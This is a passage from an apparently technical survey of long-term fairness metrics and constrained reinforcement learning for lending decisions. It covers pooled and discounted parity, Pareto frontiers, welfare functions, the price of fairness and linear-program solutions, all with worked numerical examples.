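Xu and colleagues object that averaging per-round rates gives some members of a group more weight than others. In their example, a bank refuses all 100 members of a group who apply in one round and approves the only one who applies in the next. Each refusal has a weight of 1/100 and the approval has a weight of 1. A bank trying to reduce its measured bias would therefore prefer to approve the single applicant in the second round over any of the 100 in the first. If totals are pooled across rounds without discounting, the timing of that approval makes no difference.

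They direct this objection at Wen and colleagues and at Chi and colleagues, and the survey by Gohar and colleagues repeats it. It applies to return parity when the reward is a ratio for the round. Chi and colleagues suggest such a reward for predictive policing, the share of predicted crimes that officers discover. The objection seems less fair when applied to Wen and colleagues, whose definition counts each person's own rewards. In the two-round example, A gets ten times as many loans per person as B by that count. If everyone applies in every round, demand never changes, and the ELBERT version of demographic parity is the same as that of Wen and colleagues.

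Pooling allows early unfairness if later decisions offset it. If the bank approved 90 of 100 people and then 0 of 100 in group A, and did the reverse in group B, both pooled rates would be 45% without discounting. The offset depends on how many people the bank approves later, so approving nine cannot make up for refusing a hundred.

The main weakness of a pooled rate is that it doesn't measure the level of demand. Approving 50 of 100 gives the same rate as approving 5 of 10. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, supply is the number of vaccinations and demand is the number of new infections, so a group with ten times as many new infections as another can have the same benefit rate.

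A bank can even raise the pooled approval rate by harming people. Suppose 100 people, all qualified at first, apply for loans in two rounds, and the bank approves the same 50 each time. If refusals are harmless, the pooled rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. If the first refusal leaves 40 people unable to repay, demand, meaning the number of qualified applicants, falls to 60 in round two and the pooled rate rises to 100 out of 160, or 62.5%. Equality of opportunity as Wen and colleagues define it follows the original 100 people, so without discounting their rate stays at 50%. Xu and colleagues recognise that demand may need its own limits and show how to add a term for it to the objective.

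### Which rounds should count most

Metrics that use a discount factor give the first round the most weight. At $\gamma=0.9$, round 50 has about 0.6% of the weight of round 1. This weighting makes sense for someone choosing a policy before it starts, but it is a poor way to audit a bank that has been lending for years.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) discounts the past rather than the future. In its example, donuts are repeatedly divided between Alice and Bob. If each allocation only has to be fair in its own round, Alice may end up with far more donuts. A full record of past allocations would reveal the imbalance. The proposed metric uses a record in which allocations lose weight as they age, so recent treatment counts most. Under this metric, the bank could wait for an old injustice to lose weight instead of compensating for it.

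*Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2022) uses the long-run average instead of discounting. This suits a continuing service, but it gives no weight to a finite period of exclusion, however long, so a lender could shut out an entire generation and still count as fair. The paper also replaces equality with a minimum, requiring the process to spend at least a given share of its time in each state. A company could use this to keep its workforce diverse most of the time, while allowing for resignations it can't control.

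### A rule about merit

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define fairness without comparing how groups fare. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected discounted reward that the decision-maker can obtain after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With high probability, a fair learning algorithm must satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\;\Rightarrow\;P(a\mid s,h)\ge P(a'\mid s,h)$$

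in every round, where $h$ is the history so far. The algorithm may never favour an action with a lower long-term reward, and it must choose equally good actions equally often. In hiring, this means that a firm can't favour one applicant pool over another unless hiring from it is better for the firm in the long run.

An optimal policy that chooses evenly between tied actions satisfies this rule. If hiring from group A is worth 10 to the firm in the long run and hiring from group B is worth 9.9, the rule allows the firm to hire exclusively from A. If B were worth more, the firm could still choose between the groups at random, because the rule never requires it to favour the better option. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this "conditional discrimination" and describe their definition as a minimum requirement.

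The rule doesn't reduce the firm's reward once the dynamics are known, but it can reduce it greatly while the firm is still learning. Jabbari and colleagues prove this with a chain of $n$ states and two actions, one that moves a step forward and one that returns to the beginning. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1. Until the algorithm reaches the last state, it has no data on whether moving forward is better, so the rule requires it to choose at random. With 20 states, it has to move forward 19 times in a row, which takes about a million rounds on average. An algorithm without the rule could move forward every time and reach the end in 19 rounds.

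With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a fair algorithm needs on the order of $k^n$ rounds to get close to the best possible reward, while standard algorithms need a number polynomial in $n$. The number is still exponential in $n$ if the fair algorithm may choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one. A more useful relaxation lets it favour an action that is only slightly worse. The number of rounds is then polynomial in $n$ but exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about 1,000 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

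These are worst-case results for an algorithm that starts with no knowledge, so a lender with years of records might learn faster. Still, the fairness rule conflicts with fast learning, which can require favouring an option before there is evidence that it is better. Jabbari and colleagues apply the rule during learning because the people a firm turns away while it experiments are real applicants.

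### Matching the metric to the complaint

The right metric depends on the complaint. Some complaints are about who improves, which loan counts don't measure. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes *qualification gain parity*, which requires the groups' average expected gains in qualification to be equal over time. However, equal gains preserve the original gap. If the groups' qualification rates are 40% and 80% and both rise by 10 points, the gap is still 40 points.

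| Complaint | Suitable metric | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "The bank approved fewer of us this year." | Per-round limit | Unequal totals and harmful loans |
| "Over ten years, it approved fewer of our qualified applicants." | Pooled rate (ELBERT) | People who lose their qualifications |
| "We could repay when it started lending, and it shut us out." | Discounted equality of opportunity | People who qualify later |
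| "We got less from the service over the years." | Discounted demographic parity, or return parity if the service aims to maximise users' benefit | Long exclusion followed by compensation |
| "They became better qualified and we didn't." | Qualification gain parity | The gap at the start |
| "It favoured a worse candidate." | Meritocratic rule | Unequal results for groups |

If the complaint is about the gap between the groups, the metric has to measure people's states. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) limits the difference between the groups' mean scores after the decisions take effect. This can require a bank to invest in the group with lower scores, even when equal shares of both groups already receive loans.

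One metric is often not enough. A lender whose number of applicants varies could sensibly set a tight limit on the pooled gap and a looser one on the gap in each round. The pooled limit would stop the lender from offsetting a hundred refusals with nine approvals, and the per-round limit would stop it from making one group wait years for its share. The lender should also report how many people in each group are qualified, because a rising approval rate is bad news if it rises only because fewer people can repay.

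## Adding fairness as a constraint or a second objective

Once a bank has a long-run fairness metric, it must decide how the metric should affect its choice of policy. Let $G(\pi)$ be the bank's expected discounted profit under policy $\pi$. Let $D(\pi)$ be the disparity, meaning the absolute difference between the two groups' long-run rewards. With a *constraint*, the bank maximises profit among policies whose disparity stays within a limit $\omega$:

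$$\max_\pi G(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\omega.$$

With a *penalty*, the bank subtracts the disparity from its profit, multiplied by a fairness weight $w\ge 0$:

$$\max_\pi\; G(\pi)-w\,D(\pi).$$

A *welfare function* $W$ scores each policy by how well both groups do, so it depends on their long-run rewards $V_A$ and $V_B$ and not only on the difference between them:

$$\max_\pi\; W\big(V_A(\pi),V_B(\pi)\big).$$

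A limit is easier to choose than a weight. A limit of 0.05 on the gap in approval rates means the same whether the bank counts profit in dollars or thousands of dollars, but the matching weight is a thousand times larger when profit is in dollars. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, add that there is no simple way to tell in advance what a given weight will achieve. But sometimes no policy can meet a limit, as Wen and colleagues showed for state-dependent rewards. A penalty always yields a policy, though possibly a very unequal one.

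### Pareto-optimal policies

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both profit and disparity and strictly better on one of them. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no available policy dominates it. The profit and disparity pairs of all Pareto-optimal policies form the *Pareto frontier*.

Suppose a bank has only three policies. The profit policy earns 10 with a disparity of 0.4, the middle policy earns 7.5 with 0.2, and the equal policy earns 6 with 0. All three are Pareto-optimal, since each reduction in disparity also reduces profit. The table gives their penalised scores, $G-wD$.

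| Fairness weight $w$ | Profit policy | Middle policy | Equal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 7.5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 15 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |

The middle policy beats the profit policy only if $w$ is above 12.5, and it beats the equal policy only if $w$ is below 7.5, so no weight gives it the highest score. A bank with a disparity limit of 0.2 would still choose it.

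Suppose the bank tosses a fair coin before the first round and follows either the profit policy or the equal policy from then on. Its expected profit is then 8 and its disparity is 0.2, the average of the two policies' disparities. This lottery dominates the middle policy, which was Pareto-optimal only because the bank could not randomise. A lottery's disparity can be lower than the average when its policies favour different groups, because the gaps then partly cancel.

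A weakness of the coin toss is that the disparity of 0.2 is only an expectation. After the toss, the actual gap is either 0.4 or 0. If one applicant's treatment doesn't affect another's, the bank can instead toss a coin for each applicant, and in a large population the actual gap will be close to 0.2. Identical applicants will then be treated differently by chance, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

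### When weighted sums recover the whole frontier

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may randomise, but can miss some when policies must be deterministic. If the bank can mix any two policies, it can reach every point on the line between their results, so the attainable results form a shape without dents. Each point on the edge of such a shape is the best one for some weights. Without mixing, the middle policy's result sits in a dent, below the line joining the results of the other two.

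Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that the attainable long-run averages form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon, and that each corner comes from a policy that never randomises. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that the starting state eventually stops mattering under any fixed policy. For discounted rewards, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) also places the Pareto frontier on the boundary of a polytope.

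A bank need not toss its coin at the start. It can get the same long-run results by randomising as it goes, but the probabilities differ. Suppose two policies disagree only about applicants at one score, and that applicants spend 60% of their time at that score under the first policy and 20% under the second. To match an equal lottery, the bank must follow the first policy's action at that score with probability

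$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2}=0.75.$$

A probability of 0.5 would give the wrong mixture, because the choice of action also changes how often applicants return to that score.

All this assumes that the disparity is a gap between expected totals. It can fail for pooled rates such as ELBERT, which divide one total by another, because mixing two fair policies can then produce an unfair one. Suppose policy 1 approves 90 of 100 qualified applicants in group A and 9 of 10 in group B, while policy 2 approves 1 of 10 in A and 10 of 100 in B. Each policy has a gap of zero, since policy 1 approves 90% of qualified applicants in each group and policy 2 approves 10%. An equal lottery between them has pooled rates of 91/110 for A and 19/110 for B, a gap of about 65 percentage points. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox.

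### The multiplier as a fairness weight

To connect the constraint to the penalty, mathematicians write the *Lagrangian*,

$$G(\pi)-w\,\big(D(\pi)-\omega\big),$$

in which $w$ is the constraint's *multiplier*. For any fixed $w$, the term $w\omega$ is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian also maximises the penalised objective with fairness weight $w$. The right multiplier for a given limit is the one that makes the maximum as small as possible.

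In the example with a limit of 0.2, the maximum is $10-0.2w$ for weights up to 10 and $6+0.2w$ for larger ones. It is smallest at $w=10$, where it equals 8. The constrained bank also earns 8 if it can use the lottery, so the two problems have the same answer. Without the lottery it earns only 7.5, and the difference of 0.5 is called a *duality gap*. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded, policies may randomise and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints.

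The multiplier also measures how much profit the bank loses when the fairness limit is tightened slightly. With lotteries, the bank's best profit is $6+10\omega$ for any limit $\omega$ between 0 and 0.4, so tightening the limit by 0.01 lowers profit by 0.1. Above 0.4, the constraint has no effect and the multiplier is zero.

Knowing the right weight may not be enough to find the right policy. At $w=10$, the profit policy, the equal policy and every lottery between them score 6, so a penalised bank has no reason to prefer the lottery that meets the limit. A tiny change in the weight moves the bank to either the profit policy or the equal policy. Standard methods are also likely to miss the lottery, because a fixed weighted sum of rewards turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal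 policy without randomisation.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third place between them. If the rewards for the two regions differ, the robot never visits the less valuable one. If they are equal but lower than the reward for the middle place, it spends half its time at the middle place and too little in the regions. If they are equal but higher, it stays in one region. The desired policy is optimal only when all three rewards are equal, but then every other policy is optimal too. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights during operation, raising a region's weight when the robot spends too little time there and lowering it when the robot spends more than required. A bank that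 did this would switch between the profit policy and the equal policy as its weight moved above and below 10.

Randomisation can also be strictly better than any single policy when the penalty applies to an absolute gap. Suppose one policy earns 10 and favours A by 0.4, while another earns 9 and favours B by 0.4. An equal lottery between them earns 9.5 on average with no gap, so it scores higher than either policy alone whenever the penalty weight is above 1.25. Gupta and colleagues similarly found in their German credit example that randomised policies gave a smaller utility gap than fixed cutoffs at the same profit for the bank.

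If the bank can't randomise, it can combine the objectives with *Tchebycheff scalarisation* instead. This method measures how far each policy falls short of the best value of each objective, weights those shortfalls, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the three-policy example, the best values are a profit of 10 and a disparity of 0. With a weight of 1 on profit and 10 on disparity, the largest weighted shortfalls are 4 for the profit policy, 2.5 for the middle policy and 4 for the equal policy, so the method picks the middle policy. Qiu and colleagues prove that this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise.

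### Maximising the groups' welfare

Another problem with penalising a gap is that the bank can close it by making the better-off group worse off. The next table gives each group's long-run reward under three policies and scores the policies in several ways.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Gap | Maximin | Generalised Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Q | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 28 |
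| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

R has the smallest gap, but both groups are better off under Q. All three welfare functions choose Q.

*Maximin* welfare is the reward of the worse-off group. *Generalised Gini* welfare sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and gives the worse-off ones more weight, here 0.7 and 0.3. *Nash* welfare multiplies the groups' rewards together. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) calls maximin "egalitarian", while Gupta and colleagues call it Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, and use "egalitarian" for equalising the groups. The rest of this section uses "egalitarian" in the second sense.

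With two groups, generalised Gini welfare equals the groups' average reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between their rewards. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.2 times the gap, so Q scores $5.5-0.2\times3=4.9$. The multiplier on the gap can never exceed a half, which prevents the problem with R. When the multiplier is below a half, raising either group's reward raises welfare, even if it widens the gap. A bank that subtracted the whole gap from the average reward would prefer R to Q.

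In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) compare maximin, generalised Gini and Nash welfare against four axioms. First, welfare should rise when one group gains and no group loses. Second, swapping the groups' names should not change welfare. Third, welfare should vary continuously as the decision-maker mixes policies. Fourth, the ranking of two policies should depend only on the ratio of each group's reward under one policy to its reward under the other. Maximin fails the first axiom because it treats rewards of 2 and 10 as no better than 2 and 5. Maximin and generalised Gini both fail the fourth. Nash welfare satisfies all four, and Mandal and Gan prove that, if every state has at least four actions, any other function that satisfies them ranks policies in the same way.

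The ratio axiom is the most questionable. If A's rewards in the table were all ten times smaller, the Nash ranking would not change, although A would be far worse off than B under every policy. This invariance is useful if nobody can compare a loan's value to A with its value to B. But when both groups want the same loan on the same terms, the values can be compared, and the invariance discards the information that made the disparity look unfair. However, Mandal and Gan prove that maximising Nash welfare gives each of $n$ groups at least $1/n$ of what it would get under maximin, which is half when there are two groups.

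None of these functions includes the bank's profit. The bank can maximise welfare subject to a minimum profit, or plot the frontier between profit and welfare and choose a point on it.

### Why the best policy can depend on the starting state

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Cousins and colleagues use small examples to show that maximin welfare can rule out both properties. Suppose that in each round a lender can make one loan, worth 1, to either A or B. With a discount factor of 0.9, always lending to A gives the groups long-run rewards of 10 and 0, so maximin welfare is 0. Choosing at random each time gives both groups an expected reward of 5. If the lender can also split the money so that each group gets two thirds of a unit per round, both reach 6.67. Splitting is then the best policy, even though each group would prefer to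 get every loan itself.

Suppose the groups can't share, and A receives a bonus of 5 in the first round. One loan in every later round is worth 9 in total. Maximin welfare is highest if the lender then makes 22% of the loans to A and 78% to B, which gives both groups a total of 7. If B had received the bonus, the percentages would be reversed. The lender faces the same two choices from the second round on in either case, but the best probability of lending to each group depends on which one received the bonus in the first round.

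If a lender recalculates its policy after the first round and counts only future rewards, A's bonus no longer matters. The lender will choose at random from then on, leaving A with 9.5 and B with 4.5. It can avoid this by keeping to the original plan, but over many years that means giving more and more weight to a starting point that few current applicants remember.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by adding each party's past rewards to the state. In their example, two users have already received 10 and 0, and the next action can give them either 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Generalised Gini welfare is computed with a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off user and 0.2 on the better-off user. If only future rewards count, the equal split scores higher, with a welfare of 5 against 2. If past rewards also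 count, the unequal split scores higher, because it brings the totals to 10 and 10, for a welfare of 10, while the equal split brings them to 15 and 5, for a welfare of 7.

They present this as an advantage of policies that use history. A randomised policy without memory can do just as well if the lender knows the dynamics, fixes the starting state, cares about expected totals and never recalculates the policy. So in practice, the record is useful because it lets a lender revise its plans without forgetting whom it has already favoured.

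### Fairer policies that win after deployment

Lenders often draw their frontier from historical data, treating the population as fixed. Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a policy on such a frontier is still sensible once its decisions have changed the applicants.

They write the penalised objective as

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{bank's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness},$$

with a fairness weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (Dividing by $1-\lambda$ gives the earlier form with $w=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so $w=10$ corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.91.) Rawlsian unfairness is the average cost to the worse-off group, and egalitarian unfairness is the difference between the groups' average costs. The costs come from one of the cost matrices described earlier, usually the one that counts every refusal equally.

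For each weight, the bank finds the best pair of cutoffs, one per group, on the historical data. It applies them once, the applicants' scores change, and it then applies the same cutoffs to the new population. A larger weight *post-deployment dominates* a smaller one if neither the bank's loss nor the unfairness is higher under the larger weight, and at least one is lower, when each policy is evaluated on the population it created.

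Suppose the fairer of two policies has a loss of 11 on the historical data and the other has a loss of 10. After the scores change, their losses are 11.5 and 12. The changes in the population raised the fairer policy's loss by 1.5 less than the other's, more than offsetting its initial disadvantage of 1. If the first policy is still at least as fair as the second, the second now has a higher loss and is no fairer.

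This can happen because applicants near the bank's break-even point cost almost nothing to approve. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5, so that the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 5/6. An applicant at that point brings an expected profit of zero. If the applicant repays, their repayment probability might rise to 0.9, and the next loan would then have an expected profit of $0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4$. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the next loan and loses nothing more. Approving the applicant today therefore adds $\tfrac56\times0.4$, or about 0.33, to the bank's expected profit in the next round, while refusing adds nothing because the applicant's score can't rise.

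Under Rawlsian fairness, a larger weight never raises either group's cutoff, so nobody loses access to loans on the historical data. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that every weight below some positive value is dominated if a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point costs the bank less, on average, after being approved than after being refused. When the bank counts only gains and losses on loans, this condition holds whenever repayment improves the applicant's chance of repaying again. With false-negative costs, the proof also needs the earlier condition that a refusal lowers the score no more than a default does.

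Egalitarian fairness needs two further conditions. First, the bank must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged group, taking the groups' sizes into account. It can lose on the advantaged group because a larger weight lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff but may raise the advantaged group's, so the bank turns away some advantaged applicants who would have become better customers. Second, the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other after deployment, since the gap could then widen in the opposite direction.

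They tested this on the American credit scores that Liu and colleagues had used, drawing 500,000 simulated applicants, of whom 88% were white and 12% Black. The bank earned 1 on a repaid loan and lost 5 on a default. A default lowered the applicant's score by 150, and a refusal lowered it by 50. The table shows the results under Rawlsian fairness as they varied the gain from repayment.

| Points gained by repaying | Weights dominated | Black applicants' cutoff at the end of that range |
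|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

A bank that ignored fairness set the cutoff for Black applicants at about 655, while the cutoff for white applicants stayed at about 600 throughout. The more a loan could help a borrower, the more equally the bank could treat the two groups before its second-round losses gave it a reason to stop.

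Under egalitarian fairness, by contrast, with a 75-point gain from repayment, the bank's loss after deployment was lowest with no fairness weight. A weight near 0.4 raised the white cutoff to about 700, and because white applicants were the large majority, the lost business outweighed the gain on Black applicants.

The comparison measures losses only after the scores have changed and ignores what the extra loans cost the bank in the first round. This omission doesn't matter for a very small reduction in the cutoff, because the new borrowers are so close to breaking even that the later gain is larger. But lowering the cutoff from 655 to 580 extends loans to people on whom the bank expects to lose money at first, and the simulation doesn't show that the bank gains over both rounds combined. Valdrighi and colleagues also study only one change of scores, and they note that the law may restrict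 separate cutoffs for different groups.

### When the bank gains because applicants get worse

One applicant's case shows why, in the simulation described earlier, the lender's accuracy improved as Black applicants became less likely to repay. Suppose approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid each count as a loss of 1. For an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.5, approving and refusing then have the same expected loss. As in the simulation, only a default changes this applicant's score, and here it lowers the repayment probability to 0.2.

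If the bank refuses, it faces the same applicant next time, with an expected cost of 0.5 whatever it decides then. If it approves and the applicant defaults, it can refuse next time with an expected cost of only 0.2. Approval therefore lowers the expected cost in the next round by $0.5\times(0.5-0.2)=0.15$, entirely because the applicant might default.

The unfairness measure in the simulation did not reveal the problem, because it counted refusals and the bank was refusing fewer people. So applicants are not necessarily better off when both the bank's loss and the measured unfairness fall.

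The separate check on borrowers' expected scores by Valdrighi and colleagues matters here. In the main simulation, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 5/6. With a 75-point gain from repayment, loans raise scores on average when that probability is above 2/3. A slightly larger fairness weight therefore first brings in people between these two levels, who benefit on average. A much larger weight may bring in people below 2/3, whose scores fall on average, but a refusal would lower their scores more if their repayment probability is above about 0.44.

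### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the share of the best possible profit that a decision-maker gives up to meet a fairness constraint. In the three-policy example with lotteries, a disparity limit of 0.2 reduces profit from 10 to 8, so the price of fairness is 20%. With a limit of zero, it is 40%.

Jabbari and Wang study the price of limiting the gap between the groups' mean scores after a decision. They define this price as the worst case over all possible populations and prove that, in a single round, it can approach 100% as the limit approaches zero. This holds even for almost identical groups, provided the bank is not allowed to make loans that both lose money and lower the borrower's expected score.

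Limiting the gap between two groups' mean credit scores can take away most of a bank's profit, as a small example shows. Suppose all 100 members of group B have a score of 500, and loans at that score are bad for both bank and borrower. Group A has 98 members at 500, one at 300 and one at 700, so the groups have the same mean. The only loan worth making is to the person at 700. Suppose it raises that person's score by an expected 50 points, and so raises A's mean by half a point. If the gap may not exceed 0.05 points, the bank can make the loan with a probability of at most 0.1, and it gives up 90% of its expected profit.

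Over many rounds, fairness can cost the bank only a tiny share of its profit. Jabbari and Wang consider an investment policy that also lends to people on whom the bank loses money at first, as long as a loan raises their expected score. Scores have a maximum, and given enough time, nearly everyone the bank invests in reaches it, in both groups. From then on they are the best customers the bank could have. The early losses are finite, so they become negligible relative to the total profit.

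The proof requires assumptions that keep bad luck from pushing people out of reach. In one version of the model, borrowers the bank invests in rarely fail, and each success cuts their chance of failure by at least two thirds. The price then shrinks towards a small amount proportional to the initial chance of failure. In another version, the bank lends to each person several times before updating their score, so luck averages out, and the price is zero with probability at least 99%.

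A simulation of a million people over 100 rounds used a milder relation between score and success than the first proof does. In it, the investment policy produced a smaller gap and a higher total profit than both a bank that maximised each round's profit and two banks that limited the gap in every round.

The long-run result depends heavily on how much inequality the limit allows. The investment policy never lends to people when a loan would be expected to harm them and lose the bank money, so their scores never rise. The theorems apply only if the limit is at least as large as the gap these people leave between the groups. If most of the disadvantaged group starts in that position, the policy can have a price of zero and still leave the group far behind.

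A fairness constraint cannot raise the maximum profit a bank can earn. The fairer policies outperform the other banks' policies in both papers because those banks ignored how their loans affect later rounds. A bank that planned ahead would make many of the same investments for profit alone, and the cost of fairness is the profit it would give up to be fairer than that.

The bank's time horizon also matters, because Jabbari and Wang add up profits without discounting. Suppose an investment loses 1 in each of the first ten rounds and earns 1 in every later round. Without discounting, it breaks even by round 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses are worth about 6.5 today and the gains only about 3.5, so a bank that cared only about profit would never make the investment.

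## Computing a fair policy when the dynamics are known

A bank that knows the transition probabilities can calculate its best fair policy, but working directly with approval probabilities makes the calculation hard. Suppose everyone in group A starts with a low credit score. Each loan has a 0.5 chance of moving the borrower permanently to a high score, and a refusal changes nothing. If the bank approves low scorers with probability $q$ and the discount factor is 0.9, the group spends a discounted share

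$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.45q}$$

of its time at the low score. This is a curve in $q$, not a straight line. With thousands of states, profit and disparity become complicated functions of thousands of such probabilities. A search can then stop at a policy that beats its close neighbours but is far from the best.

Wen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by solving for the occupancy measure and then computing the policy from it. The bank's problem becomes a *linear program*, in which the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

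### Building the linear program

Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time spent in state $s$ with action $a$. Time in a state $s'$ has two sources. Some people start there, and the first round has a weight of $1-\gamma$. In later rounds, people reach $s'$ from wherever they were one round before, and each round has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before it. Therefore

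$$\sum_a\lambda(s',a)=(1-\gamma)D(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)P(s'\mid s,a)$$

for every state $s'$, where $D(s')$ is the share of the population that starts there. These equations are the *flow constraints*. In the example, let $u$ be the share of time that group A spends at the low score and approved, and $v$ the share at the low score and refused. The flow constraint for the low score is

$$u+v=0.1+0.9(0.5u+v),$$

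which is linear in $u$ and $v$, although it describes the same facts as the curve above.

Every policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints. The reverse also holds, as *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the constraints are the occupancy measure of the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\lambda(s,a')}.$$

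Wen and colleagues prove this by substituting the policy back into the flow constraints, which then have only one solution because $\gamma < 1$. So the bank can search over occupancy measures without missing any policy.

The bank's average discounted reward is the sum of $\lambda(s,a)R(s,a)$. A group's long-run individual reward is a similar sum over the group's own states, divided by its share of the population, $p_A$ or $p_B$. The whole program is

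$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\lambda\ge0}\quad&\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)R(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\text{the flow constraints,}\\ &-\varepsilon\le\frac1{p_A}\sum_{s\in A,\,a}\lambda(s,a)\rho(s,a)-\frac1{p_B}\sum_{s\in B,\,a}\lambda(s,a)\rho(s,a)\le\varepsilon.\end{aligned}$$

The last line expresses discounted demographic parity as two linear inequalities. Wen and colleagues prove that the program yields the most profitable fair policy whenever a fair policy exists.

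The printed version omits the condition $\lambda\ge0$, but standard statements, such as the one in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), include it. Without it, a solver could raise profit by giving a loss-making loan a negative share of time. If the policy never reaches some state, the formula for $\pi$ divides zero by zero, and the bank can choose any action there.

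### A small program solved by hand

Suppose group B is the other half of the population and its members always have high scores. The bank earns 1 on each loan to a high scorer and loses an average of 6 on each loan to a low scorer. The applicant's reward is 1 per loan, and the tolerance is 0.1.

Without the constraint, the bank lends to all of B and none of A, because the later profits from A don't cover the early losses. The average profit per applicant per round is 0.5, and the disparity is 1. With the constraint, the bank still approves all of B, so it must raise A's long-run approval rate to 0.9. If the bank approves everyone in A who reaches the high score, the flow constraint for that score makes the time A spends there equal to $4.5u$. A's approval rate is then $5.5u$, which must equal 0.9, and the flow constraint for the low score gives $v$.

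| Group A | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Low score, approved | 0.164 |
| Low score, refused | 0.100 |
| High score, approved | 0.736 |
| High score, refused | 0 |

The bank approves low scorers with probability $0.164/0.264$, or about 0.62. That is enough for a long-run rate of 0.9 because borrowers who move up get every later loan. Profit falls to about 0.377.

A bank that assumed scores never change would do much worse, making a profit of 0.05. It would expect each loan to A to lose 6 in every round, so the most profitable way to meet the tolerance would seem to be refusing all of A and approving only 10% of B. Because A would never receive a loan, A's scores would never rise, and the bank would never see evidence in its own records that its assumption was wrong.

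The solution also gives a multiplier of about 0.136 for the fairness constraint, so raising the tolerance by 0.01 increases the optimal objective by about 0.0014 per applicant per round.

As with maximin welfare, the best policy can depend on where people start. If half of A started with high scores, the bank would approve low scorers with probability 0.42 instead of 0.62, because other members of the group would already be doing well.

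### Why the group label must not change

Discounted parity compares people by the group they start in, but the occupancy measure records only their current state. If nobody changes group, everyone who is ever in a group-A state started in group A, so the program can add up the rewards in A's states and divide by a fixed number, $p_A$. Wen and colleagues call an MDP with this property *separable*. Their formal definition also requires both groups to have the same transition probabilities, but their proof uses only the fact that nobody changes group.

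Some labels, such as disability or home district, can change. The modeller can then add the original label to the state and use it in the constraint.

Qualification needs the same treatment, because Wen and colleagues define long-run equality of opportunity for people who are qualified at the start. Suppose 100 members of a group start out qualified, and after one round 40 of them can no longer repay, while 10 other members have become able to. A sum over the states of currently qualified people would include the 10 newcomers and omit the 40. The state therefore needs a second label, "qualified at the start", that never changes, which at most doubles the number of states.

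The extra label doesn't help if the metric concerns people who are qualified in each round. Decisions affect how many people are qualified, so the group's rate is one unknown divided by another. Pooled rates such as ELBERT have the same problem.

Limits that apply in every round can be linear if the number of rounds is fixed. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) describes a program with a separate set of shares for each round. A demographic parity limit then adds two inequalities per round, and the resulting policy may differ between rounds.

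A ban on using group membership also makes the program nonlinear. Without the ban, the program can assign different approval probabilities to members of A and B with identical files. Requiring those probabilities to be equal means setting one ratio of unknowns equal to another. A bank under such a ban would need a different method, even with known dynamics and only a few states.

### When parity requires a coin flip

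Wen and colleagues use a five-state MDP to show that the best fair policy may have to randomise. Half the population belongs to the majority and half to the minority, and the discount factor is 1/2.

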